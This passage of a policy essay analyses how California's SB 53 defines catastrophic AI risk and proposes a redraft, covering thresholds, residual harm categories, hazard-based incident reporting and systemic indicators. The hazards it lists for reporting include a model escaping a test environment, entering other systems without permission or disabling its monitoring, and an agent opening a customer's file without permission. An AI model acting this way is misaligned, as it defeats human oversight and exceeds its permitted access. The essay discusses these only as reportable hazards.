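The attack would score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and count. But each new unit makes the rule easier to meet. With five units, an event that reached 21% of every threshold would score 1.05 and count too. Drafters could avoid this by combining only casualties and property damage, and setting a separate threshold for every other kind of loss.

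Deciding which other kinds of harm belong in the definition is harder. The OECD says a complete definition should capture dimensions including a harm's scale, reversibility and potential to recur. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* proposes four criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the damage, whether it is irreversible, whether it can cascade through connected systems, and whether it is collective, meaning worse than the sum of what individuals suffer. A rigged election is a collective harm. Each voter loses one vote, which rarely decides anything, but together they lose the power to remove their government, and adding up individual losses in dollars would not show that loss.

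### Leaving room for harms nobody listed

Drafters will miss some losses, however many they name. The repository's creators, for example, based its subject headings on a Google DeepMind taxonomy with six main groups, but had to add a seventh, for failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, to fit what they had collected.

A residual category can cover harms that nobody has named yet. SB 1047 had one for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Officials could apply such a category too broadly, but courts could also read it too narrowly. Judges often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. After a list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, a court might decide that "other grave harms" means other attacks, which would exclude an accidental blackout. A narrow reading excludes less if the list names losses instead of causes, because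 a "similar" item is then another serious loss.

The uncertainty would be more tolerable if developers had a duty to describe any serious risk they find outside the listed losses, but faced no penalty for an honest misjudgement. SB 53 already has a model for this. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

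### Hazards and society-wide indicators

The losses a taxonomy includes determine what developers look for before release. Nobody knows during an incident how it will end, so a reporting rule should depend on the hazard rather than the eventual loss. A short list of events would cover most cases: a model leaves a closed test environment, enters another organisation's systems without permission or disables its monitoring, or somebody steals its weights. Developers could report these within days and send monthly totals for minor events, which would keep the number of urgent reports manageable.

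The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from 2027, but the summary will omit most near misses unless the reporting triggers change.

Reports about single models cannot reveal a danger that comes from how many firms use them. Bank regulators faced this problem before AI companies did. International banking standards advise them to track how far credit, as a share of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. Once the gap passes 2 percentage points, the standards suggest that all banks start to build an extra capital buffer, which rises in a straight line from zero to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. Regulators don't have to show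 that any bank did something wrong or identify which loan would cause the next crisis.

Choosing the right indicator is difficult. Leveson notes that chemical companies commonly track leaks as a warning sign, but tracking them would not have revealed the growing danger before the industry's major accidents of recent decades. She recommends identifying the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and checking whether they remain true. For the ten food distributors, at least five of which must keep full warehouses, a regulator could count full warehouses each month and require the remaining firms to hold minimum stocks once the number fell to six or seven. The number of firms that "use AI" would be a much poorer indicator, since a firm can use AI and keep its warehouses full.

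Regulators could also use an indicator to determine which companies have duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A similar test of reach for AI would cover even a cheap, ordinary model if half an industry relied on it.

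### Written reasons and fixed test cases

A law can also require developers to disclose which harms they did not assess, without deciding in advance which omissions are wrong. Developers would mark each harm on a standard list, such as the repository's subject headings, as assessed or not. For those they had not assessed, they would say why, who else they thought was responsible and what evidence would change their minds. This would be a modest addition to SB 53, which already makes large developers publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, and makes developers explain what they redact.

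If this requirement fails, it will probably be because companies give reasons with no substance. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face with a section on risks or limitations, but about 85% contained no substantive information about risk. In nearly 53,000, the developer had left the default template in place. Most of those were small projects with no legal duty to write anything, so large companies should do better. But a regulator would still need the power to reject inadequate reasons, or a company could write "outside our scope" for every harm it left out.

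Drafters can apply the same discipline to themselves by testing each version of a definition on a fixed set of cases. Software engineers routinely do this when they change a program, rerunning old tests to make sure nothing has stopped working. If California's legislators had kept such a set in the summer of 2025, they would have seen at once that deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" made it unclear whether the definition still covered the long fraud against 200 companies, and they could have decided whether to accept that.

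The test set needs harmless cases as well as catastrophic ones, because a definition that counted everything as harm would otherwise get a perfect score. Outsiders should also keep some cases from the drafters, because drafters who know every case can write a clause for each without learning whether the definition covers new ones.

### Redrafting SB 53

These options can be combined in a new version of SB 53's definition. In the redraft below, a catastrophic risk is a plausible and material risk that a frontier model, alone or together with other AI systems, will materially contribute to any of these losses:

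- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in one incident or in any 12 months;
- more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in one incident or in any 12 months, where the yearly total counts only losses of at least $10,000 per victim;
- more than a million people without an essential service, such as electricity, for two days;
- a lasting loss of the public's practical power to replace its government or overrule decisions made by AI;
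- any other loss of comparable severity.

The list of weapons, crimes and evasion becomes part of the guidance, as examples of causes to consider. The four exclusions stay. Developers must report the hazards listed earlier whether or not anyone is hurt. If a loss depends on other companies' systems, the developer discloses what it knows about how customers use its model, and a public body does the assessment.

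In the notation used earlier for SB 53, the redraft deletes the single-incident condition S and the bracket (W ∪ C ∪ E), and adds alternatives to (P ∪ D). The table applies both versions to the five cases.

| Case | SB 53 | Redraft | Change responsible | What the change wrongly sweeps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout from an honest error | No | Yes | No list of causes | A long power cut that a model schedules to prevent wildfires |
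| Separate fatal medical errors | No | Yes | Yearly total, and no list of causes | A very safe model with 100 million users |
| Escape that injures nobody | Usually not reportable | Reportable | Reports based on hazards | An agent that opens one file on a customer's server without permission |
| Ten firms that automate | No | Partly | "Together with other AI systems" | A supplier whose customers all keep ample stock |
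| Gradual disempowerment | No | Partly | Loss of the power to overrule AI | A central bank that rarely overrules an AI forecast because it is usually right |

The "partly" entries reflect these limits. The ten firms count only if they use frontier models, but ordinary stock-control software might do the same job. For gradual disempowerment, a developer can disclose how its customers use a model, but the public body would have to judge whether people had lost the power to overrule AI. Reasonable officials could disagree about that for years. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would also still leave out what government agencies do.

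Some of the unwanted cases can be included without much trouble. An assessment of planned power cuts might be worth having, because such cuts can also kill people who depend on medical equipment. The misplaced file is a greater nuisance, since agents may make thousands of small mistakes like it, and it belongs in the monthly totals. The $10,000 minimum prevents a worse problem. Without it, a shopping assistant that cost each of its 100 million users $11 a year would count as a $1.1 billion catastrophe. The fraud against 200 companies still meets the minimum.

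The redraft does well on these five cases partly because they guided its wording, so three other outcomes are a fairer test. A bloodless and permanent seizure of power now counts. A stock market crash that wipes out a trillion dollars of share value probably does not, because the exclusion for equity losses remains, and neither does a lawful federal operation that kills hundreds of bystanders. The redraft does much worse on these outcomes, covering only one of the three, which suggests that the exclusions should be examined next.

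### The case against breadth

Critics found even the existing wording too loose. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the legislature was considering the bill, said that SB 1047's rules for developers had been "vague and impossible to comply with". It also objected to terms in SB 53 such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques", though "a lasting loss of the public's practical power" is more vague than either. It warned that an employee about to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim on thin evidence and have a court freeze the dismissal.

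The objection is stronger because many of SB 53's duties refer to a single definition, and broadening it would extend all of them at once. Drafters could prevent this by using separate definitions. The casualty and property items could trigger the full set of duties, and the vaguer items only a duty to disclose. The statute would be longer, but companies would face penalties only where the wording was reasonably clear.

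The EU's experience also gives reason for caution about open-ended terms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reviews critics' arguments that such terms invite political pressure and negotiation with companies. Some critics fear "risk theatre", in which companies produce documents that look like strong safety governance while nobody has settled which risks count. Others point out that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them, whereas bank regulators have explicit mandates and agreed indicators.

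The companies' worry about spreading effort thinly applies to broader laws too, but a safety team does not have to spend equal time on every harm. Screening 40 harms for two days each would take 80 working days, about a third of one person's year, and the team could spend the rest of its time on the few that looked serious. Two days is too little to assess gradual disempowerment, but it may be enough to notice that a product lets AI make decisions that no person can reverse.

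No single developer could fully assess or prevent some risks, such as the ten firms' famine. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position supports leaving structural harms to public bodies and keeping those harms out of developers' assessments. A national food reserve would save people whether a shortage came from AI, drought or war, and the government could build one without proving that an AI model had caused a shortage.

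This is the best argument against widening developers' duties, and it is largely right about who should assess and prevent structural harm. But the law still needs a broad definition somewhere. A public body can prepare for the famine only if someone has given it that task, and developers have no duty to share what they know about the harm if the statute that governs them never mentions it.

Politics may limit breadth more than any of this. Suppose a narrow bill would cover 30% of the expected harm and has an 80% chance of becoming law, while a broad bill would cover 90% and has a 20% chance. The narrow bill's expected coverage is 24% (0.8 × 30%) and the broad bill's is 18% (0.2 × 90%), so on these invented figures, a legislator who cared only about preventing catastrophes should prefer the narrow bill. California's history fits this reasoning, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.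 But SB 1047 also imposed much heavier duties, so nobody knows whether a bill with a broad definition and SB 53's light duties would have failed.

A legislature can also pass narrow wording and make it easy to correct. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a federal agency should be able to change which incidents companies must report and what their safety frameworks must contain, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

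The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, subject to a vote in Congress, but would give the Secretary no similar power over the definition of "adverse AI incident". California's annual review has the same gap.
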